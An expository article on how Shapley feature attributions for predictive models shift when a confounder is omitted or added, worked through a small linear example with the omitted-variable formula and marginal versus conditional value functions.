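# Confounding variables and Shapley explanations: how a variable correlated with both inputs and outputs is credited in a predictive model

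## Linear predictors, Shapley values and confounders

A Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input variables, or features. Each feature receives a number, called its credit or attribution, and the credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. The credits describe the model, but readers often want to know which variables cause the outcome in the world. The credits can be misleading about causes when another variable, called a confounder, affects both the features and the outcome.

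A small artificial example is enough to show the difficulty. Let Z, e1 and e2 be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$X_1 = Z + e_1, \qquad X_2 = Z + e_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + 3Z + \text{independent noise}.$$

For example, Z could be parental income, X1 years of schooling, X2 the number of books at home, and Y later earnings, each measured as a difference from its average. This example assumes that the books themselves have no effect on earnings.

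An analyst who has only X1 and X2, and plenty of data, will fit the linear model 2X1 + X2. A second analyst who also has Z will fit X1 + 3Z, with a coefficient of zero on X2. For a person with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and z = 1, both models predict 4, though they would disagree for most other people. The average prediction is 0 in both models, so each has 4 units of credit to divide. In the first model, X1 gets 2 and X2 gets 2. In the second, X1 gets 1, X2 gets 0 and Z gets 3. X2 therefore has half the credit in one explanation and none in the other, for the same person and the same prediction.

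### Linear predictors and least squares

A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results to a constant:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d.$$

The coefficient βi is how much the prediction changes when feature i increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed.

Least squares, the usual rule for choosing these numbers, picks the constant and coefficients that minimize the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. With a single feature, the slope equals the covariance of the feature and the outcome divided by the variance of the feature (Pearl, 2017, *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*). For X1 alone, the covariance with Y is 5 and the variance is 2, so the slope is 2.5. With several features, each coefficient in an example like this one is the slope of the outcome on that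 feature among cases that have the same values for all the other features, so it depends on which other features the analyst includes.

Nothing in the procedure refers to causes. Chen and Pearl (2013), in *Regression and Causation*, a review of six econometrics textbooks, point out that confounders are not a problem if one only wants the expected outcome given the feature, since regression estimates that slope correctly as long as the relation is linear. So 2.5 correctly describes how much higher Y tends to be in people whose X1 is one unit higher, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody raised X1.

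### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, published the rule for dividing credit in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earns by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described a player's share as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is any subset of the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the idea with a company whose employees are the players. The profit on a day when only the employees in the set S come to work is v(S). An employee's share is the rise in profit when that employee arrives, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive one at a time.

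For d players this is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all d! orders π, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before i in that order. Many orders put the same set S ahead of i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come after i. Collecting these orders gives the form that is more common in print:

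$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big],$$

with N for the set of all players. For three players the weight is 1/3 on the empty set, 1/6 on each of the other two players alone, and 1/3 on the two together. The weights sum to 1, as they must in an average.

Shapley derived the formula from four requirements, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state as axioms:

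- Efficiency: the credits add up to what all players earn together, minus what the empty coalition earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the payoffs of one game are the sum of the payoffs of two others, each player's credit is the sum of that player's credits in the two.

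No other rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts with a game whose value is 1 when every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside T no credit, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of T a credit of 1/|T|. Every game with v = 0 for the empty coalition is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines the credits in all of these games. This step uses a slightly stronger form of additivity that also allows multiplication by constants.

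Applying the Shapley formula to a machine-learning model requires first choosing a value function, v(S), which defines what the model is taken to predict when only the features in S are known. The axioms determine a unique division of credit for a given value function, but they don't determine which value function to use. Several are in use, and they can give different credits when features are correlated. The simplest keeps the known features at their actual values and replaces each unknown feature with its average.

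Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain single predictions before Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three properties much like the axioms above. Their software, shap, became the best-known package for computing such explanations.

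### Credit in a linear model

For a linear model the sum over orders collapses. Write μj for the average of feature j. With the unknown features at their averages, the value function is

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j\in S}\beta_j x_j + \sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\mu_j.$$

Now add feature i to the known ones. Its term changes from βiμi to βixi and every other term stays as it was, so

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

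There is no S on the right-hand side. Feature i contributes the same amount whether it comes first, last or somewhere in between, and the average of identical numbers is that number:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

or, in words, credit = coefficient × (value − mean).

In the running example, all the means are 0. For the model 2X1 + X2, v is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only one is known, and 4 when both are, so each feature adds 2 in either order. For X1 + 3Z, the credits are 1 × 1 = 1 for X1, 0 × 2 = 0 for X2 and 3 × 1 = 3 for Z, in all six orders.

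The order does matter in some models. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product x1x2 at the point (1, 1), with unknown features set to 0. Whichever feature comes first adds 0, because the other is still 0, and the second adds 1, so each averages 1/2 over the two orders. Lundberg and Lee mention that order can matter even in a linear model when features are correlated, if the value function uses the known features to guess the unknown ones.

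That condition limits the linear formula. The proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) is for independent features. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, add that the formula holds under any correlation as long as unknown features are drawn from their overall distribution. This is because averaging a linear model's predictions over that distribution gives the same result as plugging in the averages. Lundberg and Lee give the starting point of the explanation, before any credits, as the intercept β0, which is right only if the products βjμj sum to zero, as they do here. In general, the starting point is the average prediction, β0 plus the sum of all the βjμj, as in the two-feature derivation in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021).

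Because the formula subtracts the mean, a feature with an enormous coefficient still gets no credit for a person who is exactly average on it. The choice of reference point can change the explanation considerably. In an example constructed by Chen and colleagues, which uses zero as the reference instead of the mean, a man's gender receives a credit of 0 or −10 depending only on whether the data code men as 0 or as 1. With the mean as the reference, the coding makes no difference.

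For a given feature value and mean, the feature's credit depends only on its coefficient, so the credit can be interpreted causally only if the coefficient can.

### Confounders, causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for every variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, it is best read as a picture of the data-generating process, the process that gave the variables their values. In the running example, arrows go from Z to X1, X2 and Y, and from X1 to Y. No arrow leaves X2. The equations also have a direction. X1 = Z + e1 means that Z and e1 determine X1, so it would be wrong to rearrange the equation and conclude that changing X1 changes Z.

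A confounder is a variable that causally affects both a feature and the outcome, as Z does for both X1 and X2. Statisticians and epidemiologists traditionally used a looser definition, under which a confounder was any variable associated with the supposed cause and also, given that cause, with the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that some variables meet this definition even though holding them fixed introduces bias instead of removing it. They found an agreed formal definition of confounding in the literature, but none of a confounder, and proposed their own. Roughly, a variable is a confounder if it belongs to a set that removes the confounding when the whole set is held fixed, and no smaller part of the set does.

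Z is a confounder for the effect of X1 on Y, since holding Z fixed is enough to remove the bias and holding nothing fixed is not. The traditional test would also make X2 a confounder, because X2 is correlated with X1 and, as a proxy for Z, still helps to predict Y among people with the same X1. VanderWeele and Shpitser propose a definition that would exclude X2, and they suggest the term "surrogate confounder" for a variable that reduces the bias without eliminating it. Adding X2 to a model that contains only X1 lowers the least-squares coefficient of X1 from 2.5 to 2, while adding Z instead lowers it to 1.

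We need the notion of an intervention to define what the coefficient should be if it is to describe an effect. Pearl's notation do(X1 = 1) stands for an outside action that sets X1 to 1. This action replaces the equation for X1 with X1 = 1, removes the arrow from Z to X1 in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. Chen and Pearl distinguish how well one expects an employee in a certain pay bracket to perform from how well one would expect somebody to perform after management moved them into that bracket.

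Suppose, then, that one observes X1 = 1 and knows nothing else about the person. Half of the variance of X1 comes from Z, so the expected value of Z is now 1/2, and the expected value of Y is 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5. Suppose instead that someone sets X1 to 1. This carries no news about Z, whose expected value stays at 0, and the expected value of Y is 1. The same reasoning for the other variables gives:

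| Variable | Expected Y after observing the value 1 | Expected Y after setting the value to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| X2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

Since every average is 0, the last column also gives the true causal effects per unit, which are 1 for X1, 0 for X2 and 4 for Z. X2 predicts Y quite well but has no effect on it. Observing Z and setting Z give the same result because no arrow enters Z. Z's total effect can be found with a rule that Pearl takes from path analysis, which multiplies the coefficients along each directed path from cause to outcome and adds the products. The direct path from Z to Y contributes 3 and the path through X1 contributes 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 4.

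The word "intervention" has a different meaning in discussions of Shapley values. Chen and colleagues stress that when an algorithm replaces an unknown feature with values from its overall distribution, it intervenes on the model's inputs, not on the things in the world that those inputs represent. Raising X2 by one unit in the model 2X1 + X2 raises the prediction by 1, but under the example's assumptions, putting more books in the house doesn't change earnings. In the model X1 + 3Z, the coefficients do match the direct effects, because the model includes everything that directly affects Y apart from the noise. Even there, the coefficient of Z is 3, while its total effect is 4.

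## What happens to each feature's credit when a confounder is added

Adding Z to the model lowers the coefficient of X1 from 2 to 1 and the coefficient of X2 from 1 to 0. A standard result about least squares gives the size of both drops. Since a feature's credit in a linear model is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, the same result gives the change in every credit.

All credits in this section are marginal Shapley values. Their value function keeps the known features at this person's values and averages the model's predictions over the values that the unknown features take in the whole population. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, writes it as

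$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside S. The linear formula holds for this version even when features are correlated, whereas the conditional version, the subject of the next section, can divide the same prediction differently.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that least squares gives the analyst who has Z the model

$$Y = a + \sum_j b_j X_j + gZ + r,$$

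where r is the residual, the part of Y that the model misses. A least-squares residual has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every variable in the model. The converse also holds: if the remainder has these two properties, the coefficients are the least-squares ones.

Now regress Z itself on the features:

$$Z = c + \sum_j d_j X_j + s.$$

The coefficient dj is the weight of feature j in the best linear guess of Z. Putting this expression for Z into the first equation gives

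$$Y = (a + gc) + \sum_j (b_j + g\,d_j)\,X_j + (g\,s + r).$$

Both s and r are uncorrelated with all the features, so the remainder gs + r is too. The last equation is therefore the least-squares model for an analyst who has the features but not Z, and in that model the coefficient of feature j is

$$b_j + g\,d_j.$$

Statisticians call this Cochran's formula and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the statistician David Cox credited the formula to a 1938 paper by Cochran, though Cochran himself credited Fisher. The textbook also compares it to the chain rule in calculus. If Z were an exact function of Xj, raising Xj by one unit would change Y by bj directly and by g·dj through Z. The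 comparison is only an analogy, because regressing Z on the features doesn't establish that changing Xj would change Z.

The derivation doesn't require normal distributions or a truly linear relationship. It holds exactly in any finite data set, provided that both analysts use the same cases and ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large coefficients. It also requires no causal assumptions, so the coefficients would shift by the same formula if Z were a mediator (a variable through which the features affect the outcome), although the shift would then mean something different.

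A feature keeps its coefficient when Z enters the model only if g or dj is zero. Because dj comes from a regression on all the features together, it can be zero for a feature that is correlated with Z, and nonzero for one that isn't. If the running example had a third feature that was a noisy copy of X1, the copy would be correlated with Z but would hold no information about Z beyond what X1 holds. Its d would therefore be zero, and adding Z would leave its coefficient unchanged.

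Adding a confounder can also change the credit of a feature that is uncorrelated with it. Suppose a model has only two features, X1 and a noisy measurement of e1, the part of X1 unrelated to Z. If the noise has variance 1, the best guess of Z is 2/3 of X1 minus 1/3 of the measurement, because subtracting some of e1 from X1 leaves a cleaner signal of Z. Without Z, the analyst therefore fits 3 times X1 minus the measurement. When Z is added, the measurement's coefficient goes from -1 to zero, and its credit changes as a result.

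### Credits before and after

To apply the formula to the running example, we need d1 and d2. X1 and X2 are equally good proxies for Z, so d1 = d2 = d. The residual Z − d(X1 + X2) must be uncorrelated with X1, so their covariance, 1 − d(2 + 1), must be zero, which gives d = 1/3. The best guess of Z is therefore a third of the sum of the two features. With g = 3, each coefficient absorbs 3 × 1/3 = 1.

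| Variable | Coefficient with Z | Absorbed when Z is missing | Coefficient without Z | This person's value | Credit without Z | Credit with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | – | – | 1 | – | 3 |

Both coefficients fall by 1, but X2's credit falls twice as much as X1's because this person is twice as far from the average on X2. In general, the credit of feature j changes by −g·dj·(xj − μj), so the size of the change varies from person to person.

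The explanation without Z does not show that a variable is missing. A variable outside the model has a marginal credit of exactly zero, however important it is in the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used US health survey data to train a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, which received no marginal credit despite its correlation with the features in the model.

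Research on discrimination studies the same shift in reverse, because lenders and employers often have to remove a variable such as race. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes a hypothetical loan officer who sets interest rates at a base rate minus x1 minus z, where x1 is salary and z encodes race. If an analyst deletes z and fits a model to the remaining data, the zip code x2 gets the coefficient −r, where r is its correlation with race (in the notation above, g is −1 and d2 is r). Zip code now receives credit in the explanation although the officer never used it, and the model reproduces redlining, the practice of denying loans by neighborhood.

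Grabowicz and colleagues also found this effect in simulations with logistic regression, where the linear formula doesn't hold exactly. As they raised the correlation between one feature and the protected variable in steps, the feature's average absolute Shapley value rose in the model trained without the protected variable.

They suggest training the model with the protected variable, then averaging its predictions over that variable's values. In the running example, this turns X1 + 3Z into X1, which keeps the coefficients of X1 and X2 at 1 and 0. The resulting model is less accurate than 2X1 + X2, which uses the features as stand-ins for Z. Excluding the irreducible noise in Y, its average squared error is 9, compared with 3 for 2X1 + X2.

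Credit can move to proxies even when the variable stays in the data. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) describes a model retrained with a penalty on the influence of sex. The credits here add up to the gap between the sexes in the model's average output, so moving credit from one feature to another cannot reduce the gap. After retraining, sex had zero credit, but marital status and relationship had more than before.

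### The accounting identity

The case x1 = 1, x2 = 2, z = 1 is special because both models predict 4, so Z's 3 units of credit come entirely from the features. For most people the books don't balance like this. Write ẑ for the value of Z predicted from a person's features:

$$\hat z = \mu_Z + \sum_j d_j\,(x_j - \mu_j).$$

When Z enters the model, feature j loses g·dj·(xj − μj). Adding up these losses gives g(ẑ − μZ). Z receives g(z − μZ). Subtracting one from the other gives

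$$\underbrace{g\,(z-\mu_Z)}_{\text{Z's credit}} \;-\; \underbrace{g\,(\hat z-\mu_Z)}_{\text{credit withdrawn from the features}} \;=\; g\,(z-\hat z).$$

The right-hand side also equals the change in the prediction, because both models have the same average prediction and each model's credits add up to its prediction minus that average. Z's credit therefore combines credit that other features previously received with credit for new information about this person.

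For the person in the example, ẑ is (1 + 2)/3 = 1, which equals z, so there is no new information. Now take someone with the same x1 and x2 but z = 2:

| | Without Z | With Z, z = 1 | With Z, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of X1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit of X2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit of Z | – | 3 | 6 |
| Prediction | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The features together again lose 3 units of credit, because the loss depends only on x1 and x2. Z receives 6 units, 3 from the features and 3 from the rise in the prediction. Without Z, the two people have the same prediction and the same explanation.

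Adding Z can change the other features' credit even when Z receives none. Consider a person with x1 = 1, x2 = −1 and z = 0. The first model predicts 2 − 1 = 1 and the second predicts 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Z gets no credit because this person is average on it, but the credit of X1 falls from 2 to 1 and that of X2 rises from −1 to 0. The predictions match because the first model used X1 and X2 as proxies for Z, and their errors for this person, +1 and −1, cancel.

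The difference z − ẑ has variance 1/3 in this example, so the change in prediction has a standard deviation of 3 × √(1/3), or about 1.73. This is substantial compared with the standard deviation of the first model's predictions, which is about 3.74. Only about 23% of people would see their prediction move by less than half a unit. *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) splits the influence of hidden confounders in the same way, into a part that the features can predict, which distorts their coefficients, and a remainder that only adds to the model's error.

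Z's credit doesn't measure how strongly Z confounds the other features. A variable with coefficient 3 that was independent of X1 and X2 would receive the same average absolute credit as Z, but adding it wouldn't reduce the credit given to X1 or X2. In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary Shapley explanations are the wrong tool for measuring confounding and propose a separate game. Its players are the variables an analyst could hold fixed when estimating the effect of a treatment, and the payoff for a set of them is the amount of confounding bias removed by holding them fixed.

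The method was designed for treatments that people either receive or don't, but it also applies to the running example if X1 is taken as the treatment. The coefficient of X1 is 1.5 too high with nothing held fixed, 1 too high with X2 held fixed, and correct with Z held fixed. Adding X2 first removes 0.5 of the bias and leaves 1 for Z to remove, while adding Z first removes all 1.5. Averaging over the two orders gives Z 1.25 and X2 0.25. X2 gets a share even though it affects nothing, because holding it fixed partly adjusts for Z. The calculation measures bias relative to the estimate that holds every recorded variable fixed, so it can't reveal an unrecorded confounder.

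### Global rankings

To rank features across a whole data set, analysts usually score each one by its average absolute credit. For a normally distributed feature, the average distance from the mean is about 0.80 standard deviations, so its score is about 0.80 times the absolute value of its coefficient times its standard deviation. X1 and X2 both have a standard deviation of √2, and Z has a standard deviation of 1.

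Adding Z halves X1's score from 2.26 to 1.13 and reduces X2's from 1.13 to 0. Z now has the highest score, 2.39. The scores' total rises from 3.39 to 3.52. The scores don't obey the accounting identity because taking absolute values removes the signs that let positive and negative credits offset each other.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, found a similar drop in real data on loan defaults from the credit-scoring company FICO. They measured importance as the increase in a model's error after scrambling a feature, rather than with Shapley values, and computed it for every decision tree that predicted nearly as well as the best one. When the percentage of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, its importance was clearly above zero. As they added more features, the range of its scores came to include zero. A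 risk score from an outside agency stayed important to every near-optimal tree.

The outside score might still lose its importance if another variable were added, because the data lack some likely predictors of default, such as income. Donnelly and colleagues calculated how important an unrecorded variable would have to be before the outside score could become unnecessary. Their bounds on the score's importance included zero once they allowed for models with 68% accuracy, compared with 71% for the best model. A feature's rank therefore depends on which other features are included, even when every good model of those features agrees on it.

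### Many proxies

Suppose the running example has k proxies for Z instead of two, each equal to Z plus its own independent noise of variance 1, with X1 still the only one that affects Y. The residual Z − d(X1 + … + Xk) has covariance 1 − d(k + 1) with each proxy. This covariance must be zero, so d = 1/(k + 1), and each coefficient absorbs 3/(k + 1).

| Number of proxies | Absorbed by each coefficient | Absorbed by all together | Typical change in prediction when Z is added (standard deviation) |
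|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.22 |
| 29 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| 299 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 0.17 |

When Z is unavailable, adding more proxies for it brings the coefficient of X1 closer to its true effect of 1. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) makes the more general point that adjusting for available correlates of a missing confounder reduces the damage from omitting it. Researchers may hesitate to include these correlates, it adds, because doing so draws attention to what is missing.

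Ćevid and colleagues prove a version of this result for many features and several hidden confounders. If every confounder affects many of the features, the sum of the squared distortions in the coefficients shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of features. In the example, that sum is 9k/(k + 1)², or roughly 9/k. The result requires the confounding to be spread across many features. If X1 were the only feature that carried information about Z, its coefficient would be distorted by 1.5 no matter how many unrelated features the model had.

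The small size of each distortion is less reassuring for an explanation, because the distortions add up. Suppose there are 29 proxies and a person whose features and Z are all 1. The model without Z gives X1 a credit of 1.1 and each of the other 28 features a credit of 0.1, and none of those 28 credits would stand out to a reader. When Z is added to the model, it receives a credit of 3, the largest of any variable. Of that credit, 2.9 comes from the 29 features, which lose 0.1 each.

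The analyst would not notice the omission from the quality of the predictions either. Adding Z reduces the average squared error by 9/(k + 1), which is 3 with two proxies but only 0.3 with 29. Someone who adds variables only when they improve accuracy might well reject Z, even though it would rank first.

### A hidden effect

So far the confounder has made X1 look more important than it is, but it can also hide an effect. Suppose the coefficient of Z in the outcome is −3 instead of 3, so that Y = X1 − 3Z plus noise, and everything else stays the same. Omitting Z now shifts each coefficient by −1 instead of 1. The model without Z is therefore 0 × X1 − X2, which hides the effect of X1.

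For the person in the example, the model without Z gives X1 a credit of 0 and X2 a credit of −2. The model with Z gives X1 a credit of 1, X2 a credit of 0 and Z a credit of −3. Both models predict −2. In the global ranking, X1 scores 0 and X2 scores 1.13 without Z, but X1 scores 1.13 and X2 scores 0 once Z is added. An analyst who used the first ranking to decide which features to discard would drop X1, which has a real effect, and keep X2, which has none.

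An exact zero requires a coincidence of numbers. A change of sign only requires that g·dj is larger than bj and has the opposite sign, as the coefficient of X1 shows when the analyst adds variables one at a time:

| Variables in the model | Coefficient of X1 if Z raises Y (g = 3) | Coefficient of X1 if Z lowers Y (g = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| X1, X2 | 2 | 0 |
| X1, X2, Z | 1 | 1 |

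*Linear Model and Extensions* treats such a reversal as a continuous form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship has one sign in the whole population and the opposite sign among people who are alike in some other way.

*SEANN* (Guimbaud, Plantevit and colleagues, 2025) used simulated data to show that leaving out a confounder can reverse the apparent direction of a feature's effect. In the data, mercury raises the risk of disease with a slope of 1, and eating fish lowers it with a slope of −2. People who eat more fish also take in more mercury (correlation 0.8). When a neural network was trained without fish intake, its Shapley values made mercury look protective. The omitted-variable formula predicts this reversal, since it gives mercury a slope of 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

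The formula also predicts the size of the error. With a slope of −0.6 instead of 1, the credits for mercury should be off by about 1.28 on average, and Guimbaud and colleagues measured 1.32. They then gave the network two copies of the mercury variable and trained it with a penalty that held the first copy close to the known slope of 1. The average error in that copy's credits fell to 0.013, and the second copy captured part of the effect of the missing fish variable. This separated bj from g·dj in the formula, but it required knowing bj beforehand.

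When Z is unavailable, economists often use the observed variables to judge how much a coefficient might still change. They argue that if adding observed variables improves the fit a lot and hardly changes the coefficient, then adding unobserved ones would probably not change it much either. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, examined the most popular way to quantify this argument. This method calculates how strongly the unobserved variables would have to be related to the treatment, relative to the observed ones, to bring the coefficient to exactly zero.

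In data from a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, the ratio required to bring the coefficient to zero is 32, so the result seems very safe. But Masten and Poirier show that a ratio of 0.586 is enough to reverse the coefficient's sign. Several values of the coefficient can fit the same ratio, so it can change sign without passing through zero. Across 58 published applications, the two thresholds led to different conclusions about robustness in most cases.

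Adding a confounder can even make a correct coefficient wrong. When several variables are omitted, the coefficient of feature j includes a term g·dj for each one, and these terms can cancel. Let Z1, Z2 and e1 be independent with variance 1, let X1 = Z1 + Z2 + e1, and let Y = X1 + 3Z1 − 3Z2 plus noise. With neither confounder in the model, the coefficient of X1 equals its true effect, 1. Adding only Z1 lowers it to −0.5, because the bias from omitting Z1 no longer cancels the bias from omitting Z2. Brockschmidt and colleagues also point out that the bias can be zero when no variables or all of them are held fixed, but nonzero when only some are.

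### A noisy measurement of the confounder

In practice, the second analyst seldom has Z itself. Parental income, for example, might come from a survey question that people answer only approximately. Suppose the analyst has W = Z + u, where u is independent noise with variance 1. W is as good a proxy for Z as X1 and X2, so the best guess of Z is (X1 + X2 + W)/4. Z's effect adds 3/4 to each of the three coefficients, and the model is 1.75X1 + 0.75X2 + 0.75W.

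If the measurement happens to be right for the person in the example, so that w = 1, the credits are 1.75 for X1, 1.5 for X2 and 0.75 for W. They add up to 4, the same prediction as before. X2 still has twice as much credit as the measured confounder, though it has no effect on the outcome. The average absolute credits show how little the ranking has moved:

| | Without Z | With the noisy measurement W | With Z itself |
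|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.26 | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| X2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Z or its measurement | – | 0.85 | 2.39 |

The adjustment in the middle column has removed only a quarter of the excess in each coefficient. An analyst worried about parental income would therefore be wrong to conclude from that column that income matters little, or that the effect of schooling is robust to adjusting for income.

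The accuracy of the measurement determines how much of the excess remains. If the noise has variance s², the coefficients of X1 and X2 are each too high by

$$\frac{3s^2}{3s^2+1}.$$

Removing half of the original excess of 1 requires a noise variance of 1/3, at which three quarters of the variation in W comes from Z. Removing nine tenths requires about 96% of the variation in W to come from Z.

Guimbaud and colleagues also ran this experiment, adding noise to fish intake in the training data. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.75, so its variance was a little over half that of fish intake. By the formula, the coefficient of mercury should fall from 1 to about 0.02, making a harmful exposure look harmless. The credits for mercury were off by 1.02 on average, compared with the 0.78 that the formula implies. Imperfect training probably explains part of the gap, since the credits for perceived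 stress, which is unrelated to fish or mercury, were off by 0.99. When they trained the network to respect the known effect of fish, the error for mercury fell to 0.53, even though they had supplied no outside knowledge about mercury.

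## Marginal and conditional Shapley values when features are correlated

Adding the confounder Z to the model in the running example reduces both the coefficient and the marginal credit of X2 to 0, but its conditional credit falls only from 2.75 to about 1.58. Conditional Shapley values use the correlations between features to estimate the ones treated as unknown, so a feature can receive credit for the information it provides about other features. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should assign credit this way.

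### Two value functions

Both versions use the same Shapley formula and differ only in v(S). Where the marginal version averages over the unknown features in the whole population, the conditional version averages over them given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Rozenfeld illustrates the difference with a data table that has one row per case. Suppose only X1 is known and equals 1. The marginal value is the model's average prediction over all rows after setting X1 to 1 in each row and leaving the other columns unchanged. The conditional value is the average prediction over only the rows where X1 was already 1. With the model 2X1 + X2, the marginal value is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, because X2 averages 0 across all rows. The conditional value is 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, because X2 averages 0.5 across the rows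 where X1 = 1. If the features were independent, the two values would be equal.

Lundberg and Lee, whose software is the most widely used, defined their values with the conditional expectation. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, which gives marginal values. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, by Aas, Jullum and Løland, treats this shortcut as an error, while others came to defend marginal values as the better definition. There is still no agreed default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tabular data.

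### The conditional formula for two features

Suppose a linear model has two features, X1 and X2, and let u1 and u2 be their deviations from their means. Let s21 be the slope from regressing X2 on X1, and s12 the slope from regressing X1 on X2. Assume that these regressions give the correct conditional means, as they do when the features are jointly normal.

If X1 comes first, it adds its own term and also changes the best guess of X2:

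$$v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset) = \beta_1 u_1 + \beta_2 s_{21} u_1.$$

If X1 comes second, X2 has already given a guess of X1, and X1 adds only the difference between its actual value and that guess:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) = \beta_1 u_1 - \beta_1 s_{12} u_2.$$

The average of the two is X1's credit, and X2's follows in the same way:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 u_1 + \tfrac12\big(\beta_2 s_{21} u_1 - \beta_1 s_{12} u_2\big),$$
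$$\phi_2 = \beta_2 u_2 - \tfrac12\big(\beta_2 s_{21} u_1 - \beta_1 s_{12} u_2\big).$$

The first term in each line is the marginal credit. The remaining terms transfer credit between the two features, so the total stays the same. To get X1's credit, we add half the value of X2's term predicted from X1 and subtract half the value of X1's term predicted from X2. Rozenfeld derives the same formula for features with variance 1, where both slopes equal the correlation.

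In the running example without Z, both slopes are 1/2. The transfer to X1 is ½(1 × ½ × 1 − 2 × ½ × 2) = −0.75, which changes the marginal credits of 2 each into conditional credits of 1.25 for X1 and 2.75 for X2. X2 gains credit because this person's value on it is further from the average, so it shifts the expected value of X1 more than X1 shifts the expected value of X2.

The transfer can reverse the sign of a credit. For someone with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 3, the marginal credit of X1 is 1 and its conditional credit is −0.375. This person's x1 is above average but below the 1.5 expected given x2 = 3, so learning x1 after x2 lowers the forecast.

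The formula can also credit a feature that the model does not use. If β1 is 0, X1 still receives ½β2s21u1, which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated, β2 is also 0, or this person is average on X1.

### Adding the confounder

With Z in the model there are eight coalitions instead of four. Their values for the person in the example are:

| Known features | Marginal, without Z | Marginal, with Z | Conditional, without Z | Conditional, with Z |
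|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| X2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| X1, X2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | – | 3 | – | 4 |
| X1, Z | – | 4 | – | 4 |
| X2, Z | – | 3 | – | 4 |
| X1, X2, Z | – | 4 | – | 4 |

The two conditional columns agree wherever both have an entry, although the models have different coefficients. This is because both models predict the expected outcome given their features. If f(X) = E[Y | X], averaging f over the unknown features, given the known ones, yields

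$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[E[Y\mid X]\,\big|\,X_S = x_S\big] = E[Y\mid X_S = x_S].$$

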